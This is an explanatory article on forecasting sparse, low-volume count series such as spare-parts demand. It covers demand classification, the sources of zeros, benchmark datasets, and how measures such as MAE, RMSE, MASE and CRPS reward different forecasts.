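# Forecasting sparse, low-volume count series: when statistical, machine-learning and deep models differ and when they do not

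## What sparse count series are and how they are forecast

A sparse count series records how many times something happened in each period, when the usual answer is zero or a handful. Monthly demand for a spare part is the standard case; daily sales of one item in one shop and emergency calls from one district often look much the same. Take an invented example, the number of pump seals that a repair depot issued in each month of a year:

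0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 4, 0

The best forecast for the next month depends on how the depot will use it. Demand averaged about 0.67 seals a month, or eight over twelve months, although demand in any one month is a whole number. A forecast of zero would have been right in eight of the twelve months, but a depot that stocked to it would have turned away every customer. Starting each month with four seals in stock would have covered the whole year's demand, but in most months none would have been needed.

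### Measuring how sparse a series is

An intermittent series is a non-negative series in which some periods are zero and others positive. A low-volume group is a category, place or product whose expected count per period is small, roughly below ten. The pump seal fits both definitions, but some cases fit only one. A district that averages six emergency calls a day is a low-volume group, but if the calls arrive independently at a steady rate, a day without any comes only about once in 400 days. A part that one customer orders once a year in a batch of 500 is intermittent, but it averages about 42 units a month, which is too many to be low-volume.

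Forecasters describe intermittent series with two numbers. The first, the average demand interval (ADI), is the average number of periods from one non-zero value to the next. *Reframing demand forecasting* (2021) computes it by dividing the total number of periods by the number of periods with demand, which gives 12 / 4 = 3 for the seal. Averaging the gaps (two, four and three months) also gives 3, but the two calculations can differ a little when a series begins or ends with a long run of zeros.

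The other number, CV², measures how much the size of demand varies when it occurs, whereas ADI measures how rarely demand occurs. CV² is the squared coefficient of variation of the non-zero values, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. The seal's non-zero values are 1, 2, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.5, so CV² = 1.5 / 4 = 0.375.

A widely used scheme sorts series into four classes by splitting the first number at 1.32 and the second at 0.49. The boundaries below follow the manual of a data package for the statistical language R, held in the R Project's archive.

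| Class | ADI | CV² | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | below 1.32 | below 0.49 | demand in most periods, in similar amounts |
| Erratic | below 1.32 | 0.49 or more | demand in most periods, in very different amounts |
| Intermittent | 1.32 or more | below 0.49 | many zeros, similar amounts in between |
| Lumpy | 1.32 or more | 0.49 or more | many zeros, with occasional large amounts |

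The word "intermittent" has a narrower meaning in the table than in the definition above, which also covers lumpy series because they contain zeros too. An ADI of 1.32 corresponds to demand in about 76% of periods, so a series can be zero almost a quarter of the time and still count as smooth.

By these rules the seal is only just intermittent, and four orders are too few to distinguish it reliably from a lumpy series. Many statistical programs estimate a variance by dividing by one less than the number of values, which raises the seal's CV² from 0.375 to 0.5 and makes the same twelve months lumpy.

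The cut-offs mark where one forecasting method has a lower theoretical error than another, not natural kinds of demand. Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2004), in *On the categorization of demand patterns*, criticised the makers of inventory software for defining categories arbitrarily and only then choosing a forecasting method. They instead derived the theoretical mean squared error of three simple methods (an exponentially weighted moving average, Croston's method and a modified version of Croston's method), found the regions of ADI and CV² in which each had the lowest error, and then named the regions. They checked the result on 3,000 series from the automotive industry. When Kostenko and Hyndman criticised the scheme, Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2006), in *Viewpoint*, again described it as an aid to selecting a method.

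Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026) state in *Intermittent time series forecasting* that the 1.32 threshold is for choosing between two simple forecasting methods, not for defining intermittency. Their experiments include every series with at least one zero, and they report that the results stay quite consistent if they apply the threshold instead. Calling a series "lumpy" is therefore a fair description, but not evidence that a neural network or a boosted tree will forecast it better.

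### Where zeros come from

A zero may mean that nobody wanted the item. It may also mean that the item was out of stock, that a clerk recorded the sale under the wrong part number, or that the time step is too short for how often the item sells.

The time step is the easiest cause to see. Summing the seal series by quarter gives 1, 2, 1, 4, which has no zeros and an ADI of 1. The textbook chapter *Count data and intermittent demand* notes that the same product can be fast-moving in weekly data, slow-moving in daily data and intermittent in hourly data, and that cheap data storage has pushed firms towards finer time steps. Greater product variety also makes series sparser, because it divides the same customers among more variants. The chapter recommends using a longer time unit or combining locations to make series easier to forecast. A longer unit helps only if the decision can wait that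 long. For example, a depot that reorders monthly cannot do much with a quarterly total.

Stockouts do more harm, because recorded sales are the smaller of demand and available stock. Suppose the depot had no seals in months five to seven. The three zeros then don't measure how many seals mechanics asked for. In the nine months when it had stock, the depot issued eight seals, or 0.89 a month. That is a third more than the 0.67 a month obtained by counting the empty months as months without demand. A planner who treats those zeros as a lack of demand will order less, run out sooner and record more zeros. It is safer to treat the months as missing data, or as months when demand was at least the recorded amount.

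The same mistake can distort a comparison of methods. If the shelf is empty in the months that researchers use for scoring, a forecast of zero counts as perfect, even though customers may have left without a seal. A model that receives stock levels as an input can anticipate such zeros, and its lead over a model without that input would then come from the extra information.

Stock records, where they exist, show whether a zero reflects a lack of demand or a lack of stock. Without them, an analyst can model how often demand occurs and flag zeros that are improbable under that model. If an item sells on nine days out of ten, independently from day to day, the chance of no sales on five given consecutive days is one in 100,000, so such a run almost certainly has another cause. The seal has a one-in-three chance of demand each month, so the chance of no demand in three given consecutive months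 is (2/3)³, or about 30%. The method works well on busy series but has little power on sparse ones, where unexplained zeros are most common.

After removing the suspicious zeros, the analyst can classify each series by which model best fits the remaining data, instead of by fixed cut-offs. One model might treat demand as continuous through time, and another might combine the probability that demand occurs with a distribution of its size. The analyst then chooses between them using an information criterion, a score that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters.

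### Point forecasts and predictive distributions

A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible future value. A point forecast is a single number for a period, usually the mean or median of that distribution. The simplest way to obtain both is the historical distribution, a benchmark that uses the frequencies of the series' past values as the probabilities for every future period. For the seal, it gives a 67% chance of zero, 17% of one, 8% of two and 8% of four. Its mean is 0.67, its median is zero, and its 90% quantile (the smallest count that demand has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding) is two.

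A stockkeeper mostly needs a quantile of the demand distribution, because running out of a part usually costs a different amount from holding one too many. Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026) conclude in *fable.intermittent* that the best forecast for such a decision is a quantile, not the mean. In the textbook chapter's example, demand for one unit every ten weeks and demand for ten units every hundred weeks both average 0.1 a week but call for very different stocks.

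The historical distribution assigns zero probability to a month with three seals, only because none of the twelve months had three. It also ignores season and trend. Every more elaborate method is designed to correct one of these faults, but with only twelve observations, the correction can easily make the forecasts less accurate overall.

### Fitting and testing a model

A local model uses one series at a time. For the seal, it would have to estimate everything from twelve numbers, eight of them zero. A global model shares one set of parameters across many series, so its forecast for the seal can draw on what happened to thousands of other parts after similar gaps. It still forecasts each series separately, usually from a window of that series' recent values. When a global model beats a local one, the type of model and the amount of data have both changed, so the extra data may explain part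 of the improvement.

To measure how well a model forecasts, researchers divide each series by time into training, validation and test periods. They fit the model's parameters on the training period and use the later validation period to choose settings, such as when to stop training. They then score the model's forecasts on the test period, which they used for neither step. In their comparison of local and global models, Damato and colleagues make the validation and test periods each as long as the forecast horizon, the number of time steps ahead that they want to predict.

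With a horizon of two months, the seal's data would be split into months one to eight for training, nine and ten for validation, and eleven and twelve for testing. Both validation months are zero, so validation would favour a model that always forecasts zero, but the largest order of the year falls in month eleven, the first test month. A single sparse series provides almost no evidence about which method is better. Published comparisons therefore average over hundreds or thousands of series, and some repeat the test at different dates. In the *fable.intermittent* experiments, for example, Damato and colleagues score every series over two successive test periods.

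### The families of models

Seasonal statistical models, such as exponential smoothing and ARIMA, carry forward a series' recent level, trend and repeating calendar pattern. Croston-type methods separately estimate the size of demand and the interval between demands, which simple exponential smoothing does not distinguish, according to the survey *Forecasting* (2020). Models based on count distributions give each whole number a probability, using a formula such as the negative binomial distribution, whose variance exceeds its mean. They can also let the distribution's parameters change over time. Gradient-boosted trees take past values, prices or dates as inputs and add together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Recurrent neural networks process a series one period at a time, updating an internal state at each step. Other neural networks, including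 feed-forward networks and transformers, convert a whole window of past values into a forecast. Pretrained models have already been trained on large collections of other series and can forecast a new one without further fitting.

These families overlap, since neural networks and boosted trees can both output the parameters of a negative binomial distribution. Damato and colleagues used the same networks with three different output distributions: the negative binomial; a hurdle model, which first forecasts whether the value is zero and then how large it is if it is not; and the Tweedie distribution, which has a probability mass at zero and a continuous long tail of positive values. If one study's network beats another study's count model, the choice of distribution may have mattered as much as the network.

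### The datasets that recur

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from five collections of series. In the table, the average ADI and CV² come from Damato and colleagues, and the shares of zeros for RAF and Auto come from the *fable.intermittent* paper. The other shares are calculated from the numbers of periods with demand in *Forecasting intermittent and sparse time series*, a study of neural networks for such data. The share for M5 is an upper limit because it is calculated as if every series were as long as the longest, and some are shorter.

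| Dataset | Series | Length | Zeros | Average ADI | Average CV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF | 5,000 | 84 months | 90% | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| M5 | 30,490 | over 5 years, daily | up to 68% | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Carparts | about 2,500 | 51 months | 75% | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| Auto | 3,000 | 24 months | 22% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| UCI | 1,191 to 1,381 | 90 days | 81% | 10.1 | 1.2 |

The RAF dataset records demand for aircraft spare parts at Britain's Royal Air Force from 1996 to 2002. A typical part has demand in eight or nine months of those seven years, and the average demand, when there is any, is 14 units. Almost half of the series are lumpy.

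The M5 dataset comes from a 2020 forecasting competition that used sales data from the American retailer Walmart. It has 42,840 series, of which 12,350 are totals of the others, according to *M5*, the documentation for an R version of the data. Each of the remaining 30,490 records the daily sales of one product in one store, and about 95% of these have an ADI of 1.32 or more. They come with data on prices, promotions and special events, according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page, so models that accept such inputs can use more than past sales.

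Carparts covers monthly demand for parts at an American car company. The original file has 2,674 series, but researchers usually drop those with missing months or too little early demand. UCI comes from the transaction records of a British online retailer. It is sparse partly because *Forecasting intermittent and sparse time series* kept only products with fewer than 90 purchase records over the whole period. All 1,381 remaining products were lumpy.

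Auto, the automotive data on which Syntetos and colleagues tested their cut-offs, is the least sparse of the five datasets and the one where the choice of series matters most. Damato and colleagues use all 3,000 series, whereas *Forecasting intermittent and sparse time series* uses only the 1,227 classed as intermittent or lumpy, so two results reported for Auto may describe rather different data.

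Summary statistics need the same care. For RAF, *Forecasting intermittent and sparse time series* reports a CV² of 11.89, about twenty times the figure in the table. The paper pools the demands for all parts before measuring their variation, so its figure includes the difference between a part ordered singly and one ordered by the hundred. The table averages the variation within each series. A few series with almost no demand can also greatly raise the average ADI. UCI has demand on about one day in five, yet its average ADI is 10.1.

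## What MAE, MAPE and other accuracy measures reward when counts are low

A forecaster who knew the exact probability of every possible demand next month would still have to pick one number as the point forecast, and the best number depends on the accuracy measure. The best forecasts under different measures are close together for a high-volume series, but for a sparse one the best forecast can be zero under one measure and several units under another. The choice of measure can therefore decide which method wins a comparison.

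### Why a forecast of zero can win

The two basic measures are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE). With y for the actual value, f for the forecast and n for the number of forecasts:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |y − f|

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (y − f)²]

The median of the predictive distribution minimises the expected absolute error. Raising a forecast slightly increases the error if the actual value is at or below the forecast, and reduces it by the same amount if the actual value is above it. Raising the forecast therefore helps only while the actual value is more likely than not to be above it. When more than half the periods are zero, the median is zero, so zero is the best forecast under MAE, however large the occasional demands are.

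The expected squared error has two parts:

expected squared error = variance of y + (mean of y − f)²

Expected squared error is the variance of demand plus the squared difference between the forecast f and mean demand. The forecast affects only the second part, which is zero when f equals the mean. RMSE therefore rewards forecasting the mean, which is above zero whenever any demand is possible.

*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) simulates intermittent demand with a 0.3 chance of demand in each period. When demand occurs, its size is one plus a random count from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. The average size is therefore 5, so demand averages 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 per period.

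A forecast of zero is right in 70% of periods and wrong by 5 on average in the others, so its MAE is 0.3 × 5 = 1.50. Forecasting the true mean, 1.5, reduces the contribution from periods with demand by about 0.44, to about 1.06. But it is wrong by 1.5 in every period without demand, which adds 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 and brings the MAE to about 2.11. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), a benchmark of methods for intermittent demand, splits MAE into these two parts.

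Under RMSE the order reverses. The forecast of zero scores √8.7, or about 2.95, and the true mean scores √6.45, or about 2.54.

The simulations are consistent with the arithmetic. Ebrahim and colleagues generated 200 series at each of four lengths and forecast the next twelve periods. After scaling, the all-zero forecast had the lowest absolute error at every length, narrowly ahead of Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3, but the average of past values beat the all-zero forecast on squared error. Real data can produce a similar split. *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?* (Kislinskii and Hameed, 2026) reports that the boosted-tree model CatBoost ranked among the best methods on MAE and among the worst on a scaled RMSE in the RAF experiments.

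Choosing a model by MAE favours forecasts near the median, so an all-zero forecast does well when at least about half the periods are zero. *Are you sure you're precise?* (R-bloggers, 2019) makes the point about the median but concludes that a zero forecast will always be among the most accurate for intermittent demand. That would not hold for a typical series in the Auto data, where zeros are a minority. On the much sparser RAF data, the all-zero forecast belongs in any comparison that uses MAE. A model that only matches it has shown no skill by that measure, and one that beats it narrowly may just be forecasting values close to zero.

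Reporting the bias, or average signed error, exposes such forecasts. In the worked example, the all-zero forecast has a bias of −1.5 per period, equal in size to average demand. For this reason, Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, recommends reporting the bias alongside any MAE, and using RMSE or a scaled version of it for point forecasts. In one of Kolassa's illustrations, which uses three Poisson series with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6, a forecast of zero gives the lowest expected MAE for all three, even though average sales in the third are twelve times those in the first.

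The problem also occurs outside count data. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician, who knew the process and forecast its true mean, with a pessimist, who forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a much higher mean squared error (7.61 against 5.07). A forecaster who also knew the process but reported its median had a mean absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting concluded that whoever requests a forecast should either announce the measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or a quantile. Kolassa (2020) made the same case about forecasting competitions in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*. On this view, researchers who score a method with both MAE and RMSE should take two point forecasts from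 the same predictive distribution, the median for MAE and the mean for RMSE.

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes papers that compare methods by MAE after training only the new method to minimise absolute error. The rival methods are trained on squared error, so they estimate the mean. The new method's lead may then come from its training target rather than its architecture.

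The choice of measure may matter less than this suggests. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study in which different measures produced only slightly different average ranks. Such agreement is easy to explain for busy series with roughly symmetric demand, where the mean and median nearly coincide, but it is weak evidence that the choice is unimportant for series that are mostly zeros.

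### Comparing groups of different volume

Suppose two groups of products have steady Poisson demand, one averaging 2 units a day and the other 200, and a forecaster knows both averages exactly, so no one could forecast either group better. The MAE is about 1.1 units for the small group and about 11.3 for the large one, or 54% and under 6% of average demand. The small group looks better in units and much worse in percentages, but neither comparison measures the quality of the forecasts. The errors differ because the standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so random variation grows with volume, but more slowly than volume does.

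Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues at the forecasting software company Blue Yonder showed the same effect on M5 in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (2022). They constructed 853,720 artificial forecasts from the actual sales so that the sales in every department looked like Poisson draws around them, which made the forecasts equally good throughout. The MAE was 0.90 for the department Foods 3, which averaged 2.45 sales per product and day, and 0.24 for Hobbies 2, which averaged 0.32. Dividing the MAE by average sales gave 37% and 77%. A manager would try to improve the food forecasts if given the MAEs, and the hobby forecasts if given the percentages.

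One way to judge accuracy at low volumes is to group forecasts by predicted volume and compare the error in each group with the error a perfect Poisson forecast would have. This benchmark is only approximate, since customers sometimes buy several units at once and no one knows the true rates, but it gives low-volume groups a realistic target. Comparing two models on the same data is much safer, because random variation affects both in similar ways.

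The buckets must be based on forecast sales rather than actual sales. Suppose the daily sales of 1,000 products each follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. On a given day, about 135 products sell nothing, and a correct forecast of 2 looks far too high for them. About 53 sell five or more, and the same forecast looks far too low for those. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that selecting the best and worst sellers after the fact creates this kind of bias, which can hide any real bias in the forecasts. A low-volume group should therefore consist of products with low expected sales, judged from earlier data.

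An average of raw errors over both groups mostly reflects errors in the large group, which contributes about 91% of the combined MAE if both groups have the same number of products. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, showed that the penalty for a given relative mistake grows in proportion to the standard deviation under absolute error, and to its square under squared error. The same relative mistake therefore counts 10 times as much in the large group under MAE, and 100 times as much under squared error. This can be appropriate, as in their example of disease counts by county, where weighting counties equally would make a person in a small county matter more than a person in a large one.

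Medians also cause a problem when forecasts are added together, because they usually do not sum across items. For ten independent items like the one in the worked example, the best forecast under MAE is zero for each, so the total forecast is zero. Yet the ten items together average 15 units per period, and the chance that none of them sells is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Means always add up across items, so *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) recommends squared error for forecasts that must sum to a total.

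### Percentage errors

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value:

MAPE = (100/n) Σ |y − f| / y

MAPE divides by zero when y is zero, which happens in 70% of periods in the worked example. A common response is to drop the periods without demand, but the score then measures how well the forecast matches the size of demand when demand occurs. That size averages 5 in the example, while demand across all periods averages 1.5. Dropping the zeros also selects periods by their outcome, which introduces the bias just described.

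Even when every value is positive, MAPE favours low forecasts. Forecasting 3 when the actual value is 1 gives an error of 200%, but forecasting 1 when the actual value is 3 gives 67%. A forecast of zero never scores worse than 100%, as Hewamalage and colleagues note, so it beats any model with a MAPE above 100%.

Gneiting shows that the best forecast under MAPE is the median of the distribution after each possible value y is weighted by 1/y, which lowers the median. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* gives the example of a continuous distribution with a mean of 2, for which the best forecast is 2 under squared error, 1.68 under absolute error and 0.69 under MAPE. In the worked example without its zero periods, the mean and median sizes are both 5, and the best forecast under MAPE is 4. Removing the zeros raises the best forecast, and the weighting reverses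 only part of that increase. Forecasting 4 in every period would overstate demand by a factor of 2.7.

The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides by the sum of the actual value and the forecast:

sMAPE = (1/n) Σ 200 |y − f| / (y + f)

When y is zero, every positive forecast has an sMAPE error of 200%, whether it is 0.01 or 50. A zero forecast of a zero outcome gives 0/0, which many programs count as a perfect score. Under that convention, the all-zero forecast scores 60% in the worked example, and no positive forecast can score below 140%. When the actual value is positive, sMAPE penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual value is 10, a forecast of 5 has an error of 67% and a forecast of 15 has an error of 40%. The measure favours slightly high forecasts on high-volume series and zeros on sparse ones.

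The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE, also written wMAPE) divides total error by total demand:

WAPE = 100 Σ |y − f| / Σ y

WAPE is defined as long as at least one actual value in the test period is positive. On a fixed set of data, the divisor is the same for every model, so WAPE ranks models exactly as MAE does and rewards forecasting the median. The all-zero forecast always scores 100%. The true mean in the worked example scores 140%, but all of that error comes from random variation in demand, not from a fault in the forecast. When WAPE is calculated separately for many series and then averaged, series that sold almost nothing in the test period can dominate the average because their divisors are tiny.

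### Scaled errors

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), partly to avoid division by individual zeros. Its divisor is the average error that a naive forecast, which repeats the previous value, makes on the training data. With T training periods:

MASE = MAE / [(1/(T − 1)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋₁|]

RMSSE, the root mean squared scaled error, uses squares throughout:

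RMSSE = √{ MSE / [(1/(T − 1)) Σ (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)²] }

Here MSE is the mean squared error over the test period, and both sums run over the training data. Scaling does not change the best forecast for a series, so MASE, like MAE, rewards forecasting the median. The abstract of Kolassa's *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting* calls MAE, MASE and wMAPE "inherently unsuitable for count data". This is fair if the user wants an unbiased point forecast, but a user who wants the median can use all three.

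The following table scores three constant forecasts in the worked example. The values are long-run averages.

| Measure | Always 0 | Always 1.5 | Always 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | **1.50** | 2.11 | 3.31 |
| RMSE | 2.95 | **2.54** | 3.56 |
| MAPE without zero periods | 100% | 65% | **37%** |
| sMAPE, with 0/0 counted as 0 | **60%** | 170% | 151% |
| WAPE | **100%** | 140% | 221% |
| MASE | **0.65** | 0.92 | 1.44 |
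| RMSSE | 0.82 | **0.71** | 0.99 |

On sparse series, a MASE below 1 is weak evidence that a method is useful, although it is often read that way. It means that the method beats the naive forecast, which repeats the last value and so is wrong both when a demand arrives and again in the next period. As a result, even the all-zero forecast scores 0.65.

Scaling largely removes the effect of volume in the two-group example. Perfect forecasts of long, steady Poisson series have a MASE of about 0.70 at a mean of 2 and 0.71 at a mean of 200, but 0.55 for very sparse series with a mean of 0.1. RMSSE stays at 0.71 at every volume. Equal scores still don't prove that two groups were forecast equally well, because a group with a strong weekly pattern allows a much lower error than one without.

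The divisor can also be unstable when it is calculated from only a few demands. For the pump seal in the previous section, the naive forecast's average error is 0.89 over the first ten months and 1.45 over all twelve. This increase comes from one order of four seals and lowers the MASE of the same forecast error by 39%. If a part had no demand during training, the divisor is zero and neither measure can be calculated.

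### Scoring quantiles and whole distributions

Kolassa compares a Poisson distribution and a negative binomial distribution that both have a mean of 0.4 and a median of zero. Both therefore have the same best point forecast under MAE (zero) and the same one under RMSE (0.4). The probability of demand above three is 0.08% under the Poisson and 2.6% under the negative binomial, 34 times as high. The 99% quantile is two units under the Poisson and five under the negative binomial.

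Quantile loss scores a forecast q of the quantile at level p:

loss = 2p (y − q) if y ≥ q

loss = 2(1 − p)(q − y) if y < q

Some papers leave out the factor of 2, which does not change rankings. At p = 0.9, each unit of demand above the forecast adds nine times as much to the loss as each unit below it, and the expected loss is lowest when q is the true 90% quantile. At p = 0.5, the formula reduces to the absolute error.

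The loss at low quantiles of a sparse series is almost no help in judging a model. In the worked example, every quantile up to the 70% level is zero, while the 80% quantile is four and the 90% quantile is six. Any sensible model forecasts zero at the lower levels, so all sensible models receive the same loss there. Some researchers average the loss over several levels; Ebrahim and colleagues use nine, from 10% to 90%. For a perfect forecast of the worked example, about three-quarters of the total loss over those nine levels comes from the seven where the correct forecast is zero, so a real difference between models at the 80% and 90% levels looks small in the average.

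The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the idea to the whole predictive distribution. For counts it is often called the ranked probability score:

CRPS = Σₖ [F(k) − 1(y ≤ k)]²

The sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. F(k) is the forecast probability of a value of k or less, and 1(y ≤ k) equals one if the actual value is k or less and zero otherwise. CRPS also equals the average of the quantile loss above over all levels p. When a forecast puts all its probability on a single number, CRPS equals the absolute error.

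With CRPS, the all-zero forecast loses its advantage. In the worked example, certainty of zero scores 1.50, certainty of 1.5 scores 2.11, and the true distribution scores 1.15. CRPS is a proper scoring rule, so no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Like MAE, though, it depends on volume. In the M5 experiment of Tichy and colleagues, the equally good forecasts scored 0.63 for Foods 3 and 0.18 for Hobbies 2. CRPS also gives little weight to the highest quantiles, so a stockkeeper who needs the 99% quantile should score that quantile directly.

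### Rounding forecasts to whole numbers

If forecasts are rounded to whole units, an item that sells an average of 0.3 units a day has a forecast of zero every day, and a year's forecasts sum to zero instead of about 110 units. *On the order-up-to policy with intermittent integer demand and logically consistent forecasts* found that forecasting the mean gave the tightest inventory control, even though it produced fractional orders. It is usually better to keep the fraction in the forecast and round the order.

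Rounding can also change which method scores best. Kislinskii and Hameed scored seven methods on RAF with and without rounding. At a horizon of three months, TSB, a Croston-type method, had the best unrounded RMSSE at 0.456. IMAPA, which combines forecasts made with several lengths of time step, scored 0.462. After rounding, IMAPA led with 0.399 against TSB's 0.409. Gaps this small could easily be chance, and rounding did not change the leader at six or twelve months.

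The size of the overall improvement is more surprising. Rounding lowered the three-month RMSSE of six of the seven methods, although moving a forecast away from the true mean can only raise the expected squared error. A probable reason is the square root in RMSSE. In a test of one period, the root of the squared error is the absolute error, which is lowest on average when the forecast is the median. As the test gets longer, the best forecast moves gradually towards the mean. With three test periods in the worked example, the average RMSE is about 2.2 for a forecast of zero and 2.3 for the true mean, whereas in a long test the true mean has the lower RMSE. The RAF results fit this explanation, since rounding improved IMAPA's RMSSE by 14% at three months, 9% at six and 4% at twelve. Some of the gain could also come from forecasts that were too high before rounding.

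The usual rule that RMSSE rewards forecasting the mean therefore holds only when the test period is reasonably long. When it is short, researchers can average the scaled squared errors over all series before taking the square root.

### Averaging over many series

A comparison over thousands of series must combine each method's scores into one number. The mean scaled score divides each series' score by a measure of that series' scale and averages the results. The mean rank orders the methods on each series, giving rank 1 to the best, and averages each method's ranks. Ranks need no scaling, and no single series can dominate the average. However, they ignore the size of the errors, an objection Hyndman and Koehler raised when they proposed MASE. A method that wins narrowly on most series but fails badly on a few can still have the best mean rank.

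Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, showed that selecting by mean rank can lead to the wrong model however many series there are. They drew 100,000 test sets from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then compared that true model with one that was too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.85. With four observations per test set and the loss at the 90% quantile, the true model had the better mean score, 0.35 against 0.36, but the worse mean rank, 1.59 against 1.41. At the 99% quantile, the true model still had the worse mean rank with 28 observations per test set, and had the better one only with 100.

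The narrow model's high quantiles are too low. When a test set contains no large value, a lower quantile forecast has a smaller loss, so the narrow model wins by a little. When a large value does occur, it loses by much more. At the 99% level, a test set of four observations has a 96% chance of containing no value above the true quantile. The mean rank counts each of the narrow model's many small wins as much as a large loss, while the mean score includes the losses at full size.

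Corani and colleagues then compared Poisson and negative binomial forecasts on M5, Auto and RAF. On M5, at the 97.5% quantile, the Poisson had the better mean rank for short test periods and the negative binomial had the better mean rank for longer ones. At the 99.5% quantile, the Poisson had the better mean rank even over the full 28-day test period. The negative binomial had the better mean scaled score at both quantiles for every test length, whether the scores were divided by the naive error, the average demand or the score of the historical distribution on the training data. At the 75% and 83.5% quantiles, the Poisson was better on both criteria, so the better distribution also depended on the quantile.

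The true model is known in the simulation, so the case against mean ranks is convincing there for high quantiles and short tests. On the real data, Corani and colleagues assume that the negative binomial is the right choice, based on earlier literature and on how the ranks change as the tests get longer. The win rate (the share of series on which a method comes first), the median score and averages of ratios to a benchmark have the same weakness as mean ranks. Corani and colleagues cite an earlier M5 study in which a negative binomial model was among the best at the 99% quantile by mean score but among the worst by median score.

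They recommend the mean scaled score, checked with at least two divisors. The check matters on sparse data because the naive error can be very small for the most intermittent series, and dividing by it gives those series a large weight in the average. The mean rank is still a fair measure of how often one method beats another, which is a narrower question. Neither criterion shows whether a small lead is meaningful, and a standard significance test doesn't either, because with tens of thousands of series it will detect differences too small to matter.

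The table below gives the forecast that each measure rewards and its use for low-volume groups.

| Measure | Forecast it rewards | Use for low-volume groups |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | Median, often zero | Only with the bias and an all-zero benchmark |
| RMSE | Mean | Good for comparing models on one group; large orders weigh heavily |
| MAPE | A value below the median | Unsuitable; undefined at zero |
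| sMAPE | Zero, if most periods are zero | Unsuitable |
| WAPE | Median, often zero | As for MAE; high values are normal |
| MASE | Median, often zero | As for MAE; the divisor may be unstable |
| RMSSE | Mean, if the test period is long enough | Good for averaging over series of different volume |
| Quantile loss | The chosen quantile | Good for stock decisions at high levels; uninformative at low ones |
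| CRPS | The true distribution | Good overall score; needs scaling across volumes |

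## How much of a low count can be predicted

Most of the error in forecasting a low count usually comes from random variation, which no model can remove. The rest comes from the gap between the forecast and the true mean, and one model can outperform another only by making that gap smaller.

### Noise and missed signal

Suppose that a part's monthly demand follows a Poisson distribution whose mean changes with the season:

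mean in month t = λ(1 + a sin t)

Here λ is the average monthly demand over the year, a is the size of the seasonal swing, and t completes one cycle a year. With a = 0.5, mean demand is three times as high in the busiest month as in the quietest.

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a forecaster who knows the mean for every month has an average squared error of λ. A flat forecast of λ has the same error plus the squared distance between λ and the true mean, which is λ²a² sin² t. Since sin² t averages one-half over the year:

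mean squared error of a perfect forecast of the mean = λ

mean squared error of a flat forecast = λ + λ²a²/2

The λ term is noise, which grows in proportion to volume, and the λ²a²/2 term is missed signal, which grows with the square of volume. The table gives the share of the flat forecast's squared error that perfect knowledge of the seasonal pattern would remove when a = 0.5.

| Mean per month | Poisson | Variance twice the mean | Variance μ + 0.5μ² |
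|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 11% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 27% | 16% | 12% |
| 10 | 56% | 38% | 16% |
| 30 | 79% | 65% | 17% |

At a mean of 0.3 counts a month, even a perfect seasonal model lowers the RMSE by only 1.8%. If a study reports a 10% gain on such series, the seasonal swing must be much larger than the one assumed here, or the gain must have another source, for example changes in level, extra inputs or chance.

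The last two columns are for overdispersed counts, whose variance exceeds their mean. Tichy and colleagues write the variance as μ + fμ^γ, where μ is the mean and f sets the amount of extra noise. The third column uses γ = 1 and is close to real spare-parts demand, since the median ratio of variance to mean is 2.06 in the industrial data of *Accuracy Is Not Service*. The last column uses γ = 2, as in a common form of the negative binomial. Noise then also grows with the square of volume, so the removable share never exceeds about 18%.

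Customers who buy several units at once are one cause of overdispersion. Tichy and colleagues report that at the British supermarket Sainsbury's, about 87.5% of items sell singly, 9.8% in pairs and 1.5% in threes. If customers arrive independently, these figures imply a variance at least 16% above the mean.

The Poisson floor depends on what the forecaster knows. If a depot replaces a seal at every scheduled overhaul and has the schedule, it can predict demand for the seal almost exactly. Tichy and colleagues argue that a forecaster in grocery retail would need extraordinarily detailed knowledge of individual customers to do clearly better than Poisson.

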